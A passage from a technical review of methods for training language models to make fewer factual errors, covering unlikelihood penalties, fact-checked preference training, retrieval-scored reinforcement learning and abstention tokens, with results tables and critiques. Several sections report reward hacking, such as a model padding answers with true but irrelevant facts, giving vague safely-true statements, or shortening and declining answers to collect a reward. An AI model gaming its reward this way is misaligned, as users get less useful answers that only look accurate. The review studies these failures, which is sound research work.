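where the sum covers the tokens that pass both gates and N is the number of fact tokens. The added part is the unlikelihood loss, applied to the token that SFT is training the model to produce.

Suppose the target token has probability p = 0.70, the rival has q = 0.10, and the risk is 0.4. The penalty would lower the target to 0.42 and raise the rival to 0.19. The target would still be more likely, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, the target would fall to 0.14 and the rival would rise to 0.29, so the gate blocks the penalty. At a risk of 1, the target would fall to zero, so the gate always blocks it. The gate keeps the penalty from promoting a rival token above the target, but it also exempts the claims with the least support, which receive ordinary SFT instead.

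The penalty is mild where it applies. If both parts of the loss have the same weight per token, they balance at a p of about 0.96 when the risk is 0.4 and λ is the recommended 0.1, so the model still learns to make the risky claim, but with slightly less confidence.

Xu and colleagues averaged three factual scores: accuracy on PopQA, accuracy on TriviaQA, and the share of outputs that a detector classified as consistent with a supplied text. Compared with SFT on the same data, PRISM raised the average from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B, and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. For both question sets, the prompt included five retrieved passages, so the gains are better evidence about how well the model reads evidence than about the facts in its weights.

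The results for different values of λ make the smallest of these gains hard to trust:

| λ, for Qwen3-4B | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

The general average covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Setting λ = 0.01 lowered the instruction-following score by 7 points, while λ = 0.1 raised it by almost 3. A small weight should have had a small effect if the penalty worked as intended, so much of the variation is probably noise between training runs.

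Removing the restriction to fact tokens barely changed the factual average (74.3), but the general average fell to 73.0. If that difference is real, the restriction did more to protect the model's other abilities than to improve its factual accuracy.

### The cost of finer labels

The clearest gains from targeting individual tokens come from Li and colleagues, whose method trains on questions supplied with documents. A language model extracts the claims in an answer, checks them against the document, and marks the smallest set of wrong tokens. If an answer wrongly says that revenue declined by 11.4%, only "11.4%" is marked. Reinforcement learning then lowers the probability of the wrong tokens and raises that of the correct factual ones by the same total amount, which is meant to keep the model from simply writing less. Across six combinations of model and test, faithfulness was on average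 3.1 points higher than with the strongest competing method, and the competitors included other token-level methods. Because answers were checked only against the supplied document, the result does not show whether they were true.

Without a template like KARMA's, locating the tokens takes a separate step. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract atomic facts from a model's reasoning and report which tokens each fact came from. Hand-written rules corrected the positions when a name occurred twice or a pronoun replaced it, and the program discarded facts it still couldn't place. A second model scored each fact against Wikipedia passages, then scored it again without the most relevant sentences. If the score hardly changed, it probably didn't depend on the evidence, and training gave it less weight.

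That precaution matters more as the penalty targets smaller spans of text. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore, an automatic checker that relies on web search. When both annotators agreed on a claim, the checker was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a developer used such rejections as token-level negatives, about a third of the penalties would fall on claims that the evidence supports. A token-level penalty applies its full weight to the correct name or date in such a claim, while a response-level score dilutes each mistake among many other claims.

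## Preference training on fact-checked answers

Penalising single tokens requires a checker that can locate each mistake, but a cruder method needs only a score for the whole answer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one against Wikipedia or search results, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. The rejected answers contain the model's own mistakes, so researchers don't have to invent errors, as Ovcharov did with court citations. But DPO responds to any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, and they usually differ consistently in more than accuracy.

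### Scoring a pair of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic recipe, FactTune, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Suppose a model writes two short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. GPT-3.5 splits each into atomic facts, and a small model trained for fact-checking looks for support in his Wikipedia article:

| Fact | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Cello (supported) | Flute (unsupported) |
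| Birthplace | Paris (supported) | Paris (supported) |
| Year of birth | 1955 (supported) | 1951 (unsupported) |
| University | Harvard (supported) | Harvard (supported) |
| Start of career | Age ten (unsupported) | Age ten (unsupported) |
| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

DPO rewards the preferred answer, A, including its false claim about his career, and penalises the rejected answer, B, including its true claims about Paris and Harvard. When both answers make the same claim, the reward and penalty partly cancel. Over many pairs, true claims appear more often in preferred answers, so the training signal favours them on average. Gu and colleagues' sentence masks would remove some of the noise.

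FactTune samples ten biographies of each person and uses every pair with unequal scores, up to 45 pairs per person. The training set covers 296 people. A second set has six answers to each of 900 medical questions.

### Early gains over SFT

Tian and colleagues compared FactTune with SFT on all the sampled answers, accurate or not. In Llama-2 7B's biographies, supported facts rose from 12.2 with SFT to 17.1 with FactTune, and unsupported ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. In medical answers, supported facts rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and unsupported ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. People also checked biographies by the older Llama-1 and rated 58% of the facts correct after SFT and 85% after FactTune, so the gain was not only an artifact of the automatic checker.

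A second version of FactTune used no knowledge base. It turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This cut unsupported facts in Llama-2's biographies just as much, to 2.1, but supported facts fell slightly, to 11.3. In this test, the benefit of using Wikipedia was mostly more supported facts, since the model's own confidence was enough to reduce unsupported ones.

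In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's effect on factual precision depends on how the preferred answers are produced. Giving Llama-2 7B retrieved text raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when the team used these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, DPO left precision without retrieval at only 23.5%. Precision was 41.6% when the unaided model wrote both answers and a fact-checker ranked them, compared with 37.9% for SFT on the model's own biographies.

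Gekhman and colleagues left open whether unfamiliar facts do as much harm in DPO as in SFT, and this result suggests they can do a great deal of harm in DPO. However, answers written with and without retrieval probably also differ in style, and the model may have learned to imitate the detail of the retrieved text without learning the facts.

The full FLAME method combines preference pairs about factuality with ordinary pairs about helpfulness. With Llama-2 70B, it raised precision on biographies from 44.7% after SFT to 47.9%. Unsupported facts per biography still rose, from 26.8 to 28.5, because the answers contained more facts. Ordinary preference training did worse on both measures, with 35.0 unsupported facts per biography and 42.3% precision.

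*KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) returned to constructed negatives. GPT-3.5 deleted some of the facts in a good answer, made them false, or shuffled their order. DPO then trained the model to prefer a complete, correct rewrite. On medical questions, Llama-2 7B trained this way gave 18.0 correct facts and 1.0 incorrect ones per answer, compared with 16.1 and 1.7 after SFT. FactTune had the fewest incorrect facts (0.8) but only 12.8 correct ones. Deleting facts probably helps explain the difference, since it teaches the model that an incomplete answer is worse. KnowTuning also trained on extra questions about facts that were difficult for the model, so its advantage doesn't come from the negatives alone.

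### Preference data that rewards false answers

Developers who already have preference data can check it for factual errors instead of collecting new answers. People sometimes prefer a confident false answer to a plain true one, and DPO then trains the model to give the false one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They used GPT-4o-mini, without a knowledge base, to label every answer in a large preference dataset as factual or not. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two, making the true answer the preferred one.

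The method also subtracts 100 from the log-ratio in the DPO margin whenever a pair contrasts a true answer with a false one. If β is 0.1, the factor that normally shrinks DPO's updates starts near 1 instead of 0.5 and stays there until the log-ratio approaches 100. In practice, these pairs produce updates at almost full strength throughout training.

The researchers measured the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary DPO raised this share in five of seven models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. The corrected version lowered it in six, for example from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B. But GPT-4o-mini produced both the training labels and the test scores, so part of the gain may be a better fit to its judgements.

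### Why shorter answers win

A third answer, C, says only that Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist who was born in Paris. Both facts are correct, so C scores 1.0 and beats A, even though A contains twice as many true facts. Leaving out doubtful claims is a sensible way to be more accurate, but a model can also score well by leaving out almost everything.

The DPO loss adds to this pressure because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300. If training makes the model more likely to stop after each token, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01, the preferred answer's total falls by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3. The log-ratio between them grows by 2 and the loss falls, without any change in what the model states as fact.

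Ordinary preference data usually has the opposite bias, toward longer answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people tend to prefer longer answers, so DPO makes models wordier. In FLAME, preference pairs about helpfulness made biographies 22% longer than after SFT, while factual pairs alone made them about 5% shorter.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026, first released in August 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore, the search-based checker. The more accurate answers tended to be shorter, so DPO on pairs of more and less accurate answers led the model to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, they required the two answers in a pair to be within 10% of each other in length.

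SFT followed by DPO on the matched pairs fixed the length problem and raised average precision over six benchmarks from the original model's 45.0% to 67.8%. Answers also contained slightly more supported claims. But their quality was still a problem, as GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers in only 37.8% of comparisons.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then replaced DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and a program scores them. Their reward is

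R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × J

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term measures precision. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. Under this term, A scores 4/6 and C scores 2/3, so C loses its advantage. The second term rewards detail. With λ = 0.1, it would put A ahead of C by about 0.05.

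The third term is included because a model can also gain precision and detail by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. At the extreme, a model could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

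These are the averages over the six benchmarks:

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then online: precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then online: precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then online: precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
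| SFT, then online: all three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

Adding the detail term to the precision reward gave the highest precision and the most supported claims but the worst win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The paper's main model was trained with the detail weight λ set to 0, so its reward had terms only for precision and relevance. Its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

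The main online model has almost the same precision as DPO, so online training is not clearly more accurate here. Its advantage is in win rate, which is 16.6 points higher. But the online run that rewarded only precision had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of that advantage came from adding the relevance term. DPO might have done better if its pairs had taken relevance into account.

VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the test scores, though with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore also rejects many supported claims.

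### When the rejected answer is right

Answers can also differ in format, wording and tone. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied a case where these differences dominate. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories. They then built 52,582 preference pairs, each with a prepared answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

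GPT-5 mini compared the rejected answers with the source text and judged about two thirds of them correct. In one pair, both answers correctly described how the last man on Earth feels about the Chrysler Building, but the preferred answer was 76 words long and the rejected one 116. The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs. Ordinary DPO on this data would therefore mostly train the model to avoid long, correct answers.

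Yamamoto and Kawahara keep a pair as it is if the rejected answer is false. If it is true, they reverse the pair, so that the model learns to prefer its own correct answer to the prepared one. The reversed pairs have the weight

w = p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a false rejected answer. With p = 1/3, w is 1/2. For every normal pair that pushes the model one unit towards the style of the prepared answers, two reversed pairs push it back by half a unit each. The pushes on style add up to zero, which leaves the difference in facts.

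This cancellation depends on the difference in style being the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training. Reversing most of the pairs also taught the model not to stop, because every prepared answer ends with the end-of-response token. The researchers had to leave that token out of the loss.

They tested several losses on 4,609 closed-book multiple-choice questions about the same texts. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. SamPO corrects for length by counting the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer. All these runs used the same learning rate:

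| Loss | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) | Words per answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.2 | 56.2 | 28 |
| DPO | 56.0 | 54.6 | 15 |
| IPO | 55.7 | 46.0 | 19 |
| KTO | 56.1 | 54.5 | 2 |
| SamPO | 57.3 | 57.3 | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2 | 58.0 | 382 |

Accuracy fell late in training with every loss except SamPO. At twice this learning rate, it dropped from 56.6% to 50.6% with style-debiased DPO and from 52.8% to 47.0% with ordinary DPO. Reversing pairs therefore did not prevent the decline, and the main remedy was shorter training or a lower learning rate.

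The 3-point gain over no preference training depends on when training stops. Over three random seeds, style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% at its best point but only 56.8% at the end, barely above the starting model, and one run ended below it. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gain to reversing pairs, because accuracy was only 55.8% when they dropped those pairs instead. But that run used the higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%, so the like-for-like difference is 0.8 points.

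The style effects also did not cancel in practice. At its best point, the model wrote about 200 words per answer, seven times as many as before. It typically retold part of the story before choosing an option, which may help it find the answer regardless of the loss used in training. When it chose wrongly, it tended to tell a coherent but false version of the story, and a multiple-choice score doesn't count those false statements. The comparison has no SFT run on the prepared answers, which also include reasoning, though one would have been a useful control.

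A second experiment gives better support for reversing pairs. It used 8,819 facts that had changed over time, such as the footballer Brian Kidd's move from Manchester United to Arsenal in 1974, and asked about both the old and the new fact. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Continued pretraining only | Then DPO | Then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
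| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

DPO harmed Qwen3-8B most, where 87% of the rejected answers were correct, and Gemma4-E2B least, where 27% were. Gemma's answers averaged ten words both before and after style-debiased training, so longer answers can't explain its gain. But the training pairs covered the same facts as the test, so the experiment measures how reliably a model retrieves facts it was just trained on.

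Correcting for length alone has unpredictable effects. SamPO cut answers to two words in the multiple-choice experiment, but it produced longer answers than ordinary DPO in *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human preferences. In the same paper, a method with an explicit length penalty overcorrected and came to favour the shorter answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings with such a penalty.

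### Scoring new answers against retrieved evidence

Training on a fixed set of preference pairs can penalise only the mistakes the model made when the pairs were collected. Online training also covers mistakes that appear later. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) combined online training with a simple reward. A search component finds relevant passages among web pages collected for each prompt, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the check finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

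They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and measured the share of unsupported claims in its long answers, averaged over two tests. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, and higher is better:

| Training | Unsupported claims (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most accurate of eight answers | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| DPO on a pair from the eight | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 |
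| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 53.9 |

The second and third rows are useful for judging the contrastive term because both methods drew on the same eight answers per prompt and the DPO pairs were matched for length. Imitating the best answer lowered the share of unsupported claims by 1 point, while contrasting a better answer with a worse one lowered it by 8.5. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the reductions were 2.4 and 7.5 points.

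The two online rewards affected accuracy similarly but helpfulness very differently. With VeriScore as the reward, the model increasingly made vague statements that were safely true. The binary reward gives no partial credit for adding such statements to an answer that contains a mistake.

Rewarding an answer only if it contains no errors gives the model a strong incentive to say less. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes 35% of the time and one with thirty claims passes 4% of the time. After training, the model's biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0. Nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims, as the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to abstain, which counts as a success under this reward. On PopQA, it declined 55% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71%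 to 27%.

Only the KL penalty keeps the model from collecting the reward with very short, uninformative answers, as it did when the penalty was weaker. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates recall as well as precision, which would detect this behavior.

The binary reward would also miss a fabrication that no retrieved page contradicts, such as an invented trip to Mars, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. An answer with one mistake also gets the same 0 as an answer with twenty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the reward as sparse but robust.

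### When online training is contrastive

Both projects used versions of GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt. Chen, Asai and colleagues give each answer the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that pass have an advantage of +1.73 and the six that fail have −0.58. This is a contrastive objective with two positives and six negatives. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and there is no contrast to learn from.

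If the mean reward were not subtracted, failed answers would have a weight of 0 and passing answers a weight of 1. Training would then be cross-entropy on the passing answers, which is supervised fine-tuning on filtered data. The same retrieval-based reward can therefore be used for either contrastive training or ordinary fine-tuning.

The two versions differ less than they seem to when the answers are fresh samples from the current model. The gradient of ln π(y|x) averages to zero over everything the model might write, so subtracting a constant from all the rewards leaves the average training step unchanged and mainly makes individual steps less noisy. This no longer holds for a fixed set of answers once the model has moved away from them, so in DPO the rejected answers can change the direction of training as well as the noise.

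## Whether the gain is knowledge, recall or silence

A model can make fewer factual errors by learning facts it lacked, getting better at recalling facts it already stored, or declining to answer more often. The model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a binary reward gave far fewer wrong answers on PopQA, but it also declined more than half of the questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Four different changes could each bring the number of wrong answers down to 40:

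| Change | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Learns 20 new facts | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Recalls 20 facts it had already stored | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Declines 20 questions it would have got wrong | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Declines a third of all questions at random | 27 | 40 | 33 |

Counting declined answers helps distinguish a gain due to silence from one due to knowledge or recall, and shows whether the silence is useful. If the model declines only questions it would have got wrong, the share of attempted answers that are correct rises from 40% to 50%. Declining at random leaves that share at 40% and loses 13 correct answers.

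Learning and recall produce the same counts, so distinguishing them requires other tests, such as asking about facts outside the training set, where any gain must come from better recall or guessing. PretrainRL's results can't distinguish the two, because Liu and colleagues probably tested the models on the questions used in training.

Another test is to sample many answers from the original model. If the right answer turns up occasionally, the model may have stored the fact without being able to produce it reliably. The test works less well when there are few plausible answers. A model that picks a year at random from the right decade has a 57% chance of being correct at least once in eight attempts.

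### Better recall of facts outside the training set

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used both tests. They trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short questions closed-book, giving only a single name or phrase with no reasoning. They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, including 310 of the 3,610 in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

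They compared four training methods:

- SFT on the reference answers.
- DPO, with the reference answer preferred to the model's most frequent wrong answer in 16 samples, which is a hard negative.
- Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes five answers to each question and trains on a correct one with cross-entropy. This repeats with new answers up to 15 times.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using five new answers to each question. A correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

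These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three models:

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 55.9 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 26.2 | 57.3 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 29.7 | 59.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 65.2 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

DPO on hard negatives gained less than 2 points on every test. Reinforcement learning gained 14 points on Natural Questions, and about as much with larger models such as Qwen2.5-72B, which went from 34.6% to 49.6%.

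Yang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's better results to training on the model's own current answers and learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Rejection fine-tuning also uses the model's own answers but never penalises the wrong ones, so its 9-point deficit on Natural Questions suggests that the contrast between right and wrong answers helps. But the two methods differ in other ways too. GRPO samples new answers throughout training, while rejection fine-tuning samples them once per round. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes. A right answer has an advantage of +2 if it is the only right one of five, but +0.5 if four are right.

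To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained models, then looked at the questions these models got wrong when always choosing the most probable next token. The trained model answered about 52% of these questions correctly when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were right, and about 84% when at least 65 were right.

On Natural Questions, the trained models found the right answer in one or two samples about as often as the untrained models did in 16 or 32. With 256 samples, the gap between trained and untrained models narrowed substantially. This is good evidence that training mostly made answers the models already stored more likely to be sampled. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model barely helped, because that answer was often wrong.

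Some results are harder to explain as recall. The trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions for which none of the 128 samples was right. Yang and colleagues think these facts were stored but deeply suppressed. This is plausible, because an answer with a 1-in-500 chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 128 samples 77% of the time. But better guessing could also produce some of these correct answers.

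The most useful training questions were those the untrained model never got right in 128 samples. In experiments with equal amounts of data, training on these alone gave 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70% for partly accessible facts and 31% for easily accessible ones. These percentages add up to more than 100, so they aren't shares of the original gain. They do show that discarding every question the model appears unable to answer may remove valuable data. The case for keeping such questions applies only when the model trains on its own correct answers, since Gekhman and colleagues showed that SFT on unknown facts can do harm.

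### How much of the gain comes from the judge

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked answers as correct or incorrect in both training and testing. Yang and colleagues compared its marks with human judgements of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. It accepted no answers that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and 5 of the 64 from after. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from answers that are easier to recognise as correct. Applying these error rates to the Natural Questions averages would reduce the gain from 14 points to about 12. The samples are small, but the correction is unlikely to eliminate the gain.

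The choice of judge matters much more during training. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, the average gain on Natural Questions fell to 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, because few answers match exactly. An exact-match reward also penalises correct answers that use another name, such as "Warszawa" for "Warsaw".

No method helped on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be difficult for advanced models. Before training, the models answered only about 4% correctly, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. The reward also did not encourage the models to decline to answer.

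### Transfer from short questions

DPO did much better in *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which built its preference pairs differently, taking both the preferred and the rejected answer from the model itself. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) later renamed the method PKUE, for "precise knowledge utilization enhancement".

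GPT-4 wrote roughly 181,000 short questions with reference answers, based on popular entries in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The model being trained answered each training question eight times, and a checker compared its answers with the reference. DPO then trained the model to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. The test questions came from different encyclopedia entries, so the model could not do well by memorising the training answers.

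These are the percentages of correct answers on the test questions:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| DPO on its own correct and wrong answers | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO on GPT-4's correct and wrong answers | 55.8 | 49.1 |

Comparing the second and third rows nearly isolates the effect of the contrastive term. Compared with SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO scored 3.4 points higher for Qwen2-7B and 6 points higher for Baichuan1. For Baichuan1, training on all the correct answers instead of one per question raised the SFT score only to 52.4%, so a shortage of correct examples doesn't explain the difference.

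The gain can't come from models declining to answer either, because the grader counted "I don't know" as wrong and fewer than about 2% of answers were evasive. The most likely explanation is better recall of facts the models already knew. For Baichuan1, at least one of eight varied answers was right far more often than its single standard answer.

The source of the preferred answers strongly affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-4's correct answers with Baichuan1's own wrong ones, accuracy fell to 5.4%. The two kinds of answer differed greatly in style, so the model could satisfy the loss without becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues also paired reference answers with the model's own errors, but their prompt asked for a single name or phrase. This kept the answers more alike, which may explain why DPO only failed to help rather than sharply reducing accuracy. Their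 results don't rule out that DPO on better-matched pairs would improve recall.

PKUE also improved results on tests that differed from the training questions. Qwen2-7B's score rose from 80.9% to 82.2% on Chinese multiple-choice exams and from 52.8% to 54.5% on TruthfulQA. Averaged over six tests, including one of general abilities, Qwen2-7B gained 2.2 points and Baichuan1 gained 3.9. FactTune, which trains on long answers, raised Qwen2-7B's average by 0.2 points and lowered Baichuan1's by 0.7. PKUE's gains on these tests are modest and may partly come from generally better answers, since helpfulness also improved on another test.

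### Scoring that rewards guessing

Neither of these projects gave the models any credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring is a main reason factual errors survive after pretraining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

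Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these penalties to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate test for factual errors has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

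The same scoring problem can arise inside a contrastive objective. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a question and declines once. With a binary reward, all five attempts score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead and the refusal still scores 0, the average is −0.8, and the normalized advantage is +2 for the refusal and −0.5 for each wrong answer. Training then makes the model more likely to decline that question. With DPO, a checker that marks refusals as wrong can even make "I don't know" the rejected response in a pair.

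*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that current scoring encourages guessing, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of errors, which scoring only amplifies. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that errors are inevitable. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and decline everything else.

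That example shows that a system can avoid errors by staying silent on most questions. Changing the scoring can remove the incentive to guess, but it can't supply a missing fact, and it helps only if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated in this sense but that later training can make them less so.

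### A token for doubtful predictions

Abstention can also be part of the training loss. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, describe a method called SEAL, which adds a special "reject" token to the vocabulary. When the model's top choice differs from the correct token, SEAL moves part of the training target to the reject token:

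α = τ × (1 − p(correct)/p(top choice))

The correct token keeps a share of 1 − α, and τ caps the reject token's share. With the recommended τ of 0.5, a model that gives Paris a probability of 0.30 and Montreal 0.50 has an α of 0.2, so the target is 80% Paris and 20% reject. If Paris had a probability close to zero, the target would be split almost evenly. Splitting the target this way addresses the worry that SFT trains a model to assert facts it doesn't know.

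SEAL doesn't penalize a specific wrong answer such as Montreal, so it needs no false statements. It applies the unlikelihood loss only to the reject token, and only when the model already ranks the correct token first, to keep the model from rejecting everything.

In the main experiments, the model never outputs the reject token. Instead, the system searches for an answer and penalises candidates that give the token a high probability along the way. These are the average accuracies on four sets of short questions, in percent:

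| Model | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 38.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.6 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40.1 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 38.9 |

SEAL beat SFT and DPO with all three models, but it beat the untuned model only with Llama. With the other two, it mainly offset some of the loss from fine-tuning. SEAL also searches over eight candidate answers at a time, whereas the other methods take the most probable next token. Without the search, SEAL's advantage over SFT with Llama falls from 3.4 points to 1.9.

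On biographies, fine-tuning reduced both the number of correct claims and factual precision, even with SEAL. The untuned Llama model produced 29.3 correct claims per question with a factual precision of 33.1%. With SEAL, it produced 17.7 correct claims at 29.8%. SFT did worse than SEAL on both measures.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which the system discards the unfinished answer and writes a refusal if the model generates the reject token. When asked who wrote the lyrics to "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother", the ordinary fine-tuned model answered Bob Dylan, while the SEAL model answered that it was not sure. The dataset's reference answer was Bobby Scott, but he wrote the music and Bob Russell wrote the lyrics.

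The reject token's probability is a useful but imperfect guide to what the model knows. In a PopQA sample, that probability was below 0.1 for 75% of known facts, and the token was among the model's top three choices for 78% of unknown facts. Raising τ makes the model decline more unknown questions but answer fewer known ones correctly. SEAL handled this trade-off better than R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to refuse questions it can't answer.

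### Soft prompts that penalise false answers

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, combine a contrastive penalty with an explicit refusal without changing the model's weights. They train a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors that the system places before each question. For Gemma 3 12B, the prompt has 40 vectors and about 1.2 million trainable numbers, or 0.009% of the model's size.

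Each contrastive training example has a question, a correct answer f and a false answer h. With a for a refusal such as "I don't know" and CE for the average cross-entropy per token, the loss is

L = (1 − μ) CE(a) + μ CE(f) − λ CE(h) + β KL

The first two terms train the model both to refuse and to answer the same question. For Gemma, μ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 during training, which shifts the emphasis from refusing to answering. The third term lowers the probability of the false answer, and the KL term limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. A separate loss, computed on 27,000 correct answers from TriviaQA, is meant to preserve the model's ability to answer.

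The penalty term in this loss, −λ CE(h), has no lower bound, unlike the unlikelihood loss. It keeps falling as a false answer becomes less probable, which can cause the squeezing effect. The KL term is the main safeguard against this.

Siddiqui and colleagues report correct, wrong and declined answers separately, which makes the sources of the gain visible. These are some of their results, in percent, with the original model's figure before the arrow:

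| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MedHallu | 29.0 → 29.7 | 62.0 → 57.7 | 9.0 → 12.7 |
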